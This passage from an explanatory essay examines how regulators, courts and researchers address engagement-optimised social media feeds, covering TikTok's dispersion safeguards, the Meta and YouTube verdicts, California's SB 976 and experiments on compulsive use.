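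YouTube seems to have a similar problem. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study of more than 20,000 users, estimated that the "not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as an indicator, rely more on stated preferences, and make its controls easier to find. If TikTok followed the first suggestion by no longer rewarding predicted viewing time in its scoring formula, it would change the system's objective. If it also removed past viewing time from the model's inputs, the model would have less information about each person and would probably predict less accurately.

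### What TikTok does about repetition

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledges that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. TikTok's main remedy is a set of "dispersion models" meant to avoid runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company rated the remaining risk as medium.

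Isola points out that TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows. TikTok based the rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so the removal figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

Better content understanding could improve dispersion, a safeguard that spaces out videos on the same theme. To disperse videos about extreme dieting, for example, a system has to recognise the theme in a recipe, a gym routine and a joke. For dispersion to work, the company also has to give the rule enough weight to override predicted engagement.

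TikTok has run an experiment on a safeguard of this kind. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026), citing an internal document obtained by Bloomberg, reports that the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of users. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the group at 15 million Americans. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks. Sadness or personal struggles were themes in 73% of them, and 10% broke the company's rules on suicide and self-harm.

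One death is not enough to establish what the safeguard would have prevented. Comparing the two groups could provide much better evidence, because TikTok assigned people at random and changed one rule. But the senators who wrote to TikTok said it ran the test to learn how the protection affected its business, and TikTok has not published any comparison of users' well-being. The company told Bloomberg that it continues to invest in detecting and removing content that violates its guidelines.

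New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok ran a second set of experiments (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). According to the lawsuit, in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who tried to reset their recommendations a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing, while others got the working tool. It allegedly then compared the two groups' time on the app and advertising revenue. TikTok said that it regularly tests new features, as most companies do, and has broadly denied New York's allegations. In September 2026 it agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million to settle a similar case, and to change how the app works for teenagers there.

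TikTok also rejected the Commission's November findings, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying it gives users direct control over what they see. It can still contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

### The American verdicts

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

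KGM's lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They also criticised beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). These are all features of the deployment, but the lawyers had a strong legal reason to choose them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what their users post, and the jurors were told to disregard the content KGM had seen. The verdict therefore does not establish that autoplay did more harm than the choice of videos.

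The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in KGM's harm, not whether it was the sole cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not social media, and that KGM had watched about one minute of Shorts a day on average. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

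A New Mexico case examined Meta's objective in more detail. It had two phases, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In the first, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set a penalty of $375 million, as PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal category for harms to the community at large.

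The judge ruled on 6 August that they were, because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, and limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on the two apps combined, or about three hours a day. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he also required warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, but set no deadline for them. Meta said it would appeal.

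The judge blamed the objective but did not order Meta to change it. He declined to order changes to autoplay and infinite scroll because they directly affect how content appears, and such an order might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* quotes him as calling the state's proposals on recommendations "vague and aspirational". Critics told Education Week (2026) that the ruling had missed some of the most harmful features. A 90-hour limit reduces the heaviest use but gives Meta no reason to change how it ranks content before users reach the limit.

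### Personalisation and default settings

California's SB 976 targets personalisation itself by barring platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", which are feeds built from a person's past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend key provisions, but Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. His ruling is preliminary, and he made it because the companies seemed unlikely to win their free-speech challenge.

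The companies had argued that arranging a feed is a form of expression. Davila replied that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests, produced by predictive modelling. He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, not because its directors like cats.

Comparing the feed to a mirror leaves out the company's choice of weights. Depending on those weights, the same predictions can put a holiday photograph, a political argument or a repair guide first. SB 976 would keep a minor's history out of the ranking model, making it much less able to predict what that minor will do. But a feed could still rank posts by their general popularity, so the law doesn't remove engagement as an objective.

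The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, comes closer to doing so. According to Martin, it would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. A formula that also gave a small weight to survey answers might therefore comply.

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, which changes who uses the feed but not how it works. It also plans to make feeds chronological by default, which would remove both the recommender model and the engagement objective from the feed people see first. The effect would depend on how many people switch back to the recommended feed.

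| Action | Ranking model | Objective | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, February | Personalised recommender (partly) | Personalised recommender (partly) | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, weak time limits |
| Commission, November | Not singled out | Viewing time outweighs stated choices; repetition | Controls that are hard to find and use |
| Los Angeles verdict | Not singled out | Not singled out | Endless feeds, autoplay, notifications |
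| New Mexico judgment | Not singled out | Optimising engagement | Time limits and warnings ordered |
| California's SB 976 | Use of past behaviour | Left to the company | Parental consent, one-hour default, age checks |
| Australia's plan | Removed by default | Removed by default | Choice of default feed |

### Experiments on compulsive use

The legal cases are based on the assumption that many people use these apps more than they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with about 2,000 American smartphone users in *Digital Addiction* (2022). For three weeks, they paid one group to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The group still used them less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Another group received a tool for setting their own daily limits, which someone with perfect self-control would not need.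 It cut their use by 16%.

From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who uses it for two hours. The estimate depends on their economic model of habit and temptation. It also treats each app as a whole, so the 37 minutes could be due to the ranking, notifications or friends' messages. The experiment took place during the pandemic and did not include TikTok.

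Studies of single features are smaller. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some of 76 Netflix users turn off autoplay, and found that this significantly shortened their sessions and their daily viewing. The recommender stayed the same, so autoplay by itself can prolong viewing. But Netflix episodes are long, and the effect might be different for 20-second videos.

In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who received notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and less stressed than those who got them as usual, but those who received none became more anxious about missing something.

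Ranking also affects how much time people spend on a platform. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook users who got a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time there. The experiment did not establish how much of the lost time they had wanted to spend.

### Mental health and the word "addiction"

The largest experiments on leaving social media found small benefits. In parallel experiments, the 2020 election project paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that an index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram, compared with people who stayed off for only one week. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The participants were adults, so the results don't show how leaving would affect a 13-year-old,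 and a small average effect could hide serious harm to a few people.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts that social media damages mental health, found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think the harm is substantial, objected that he had mixed very short breaks from social media with longer ones. They argue that a day without an app may mostly make people miss it, while the benefits take weeks to appear.

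Other researchers accept that people overuse these apps but object to calling it addiction. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025), Anderson and Wood found that 18% of the American Instagram users they surveyed felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They think frequent use is usually habit. In a further experiment, people prompted to think of their use as addiction felt less able to control it.

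The questionnaires can also be too inclusive. Satchell and colleagues (2021) adapted one to ask about spending time with friends in person, and 69% of their 807 respondents qualified as "addicted". The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, does not recognise social media addiction as a disorder, but the European and American cases don't depend on a diagnosis. The Commission wrote of "compulsive behaviour" and reduced self-control, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment is more direct evidence of these than of addiction.

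People may also stay on an app because everyone they know uses it, even if they would prefer to be without it. Bursztyn and colleagues studied American university students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. A weaker ranking model or a break reminder would do little to reduce this social pressure to stay.
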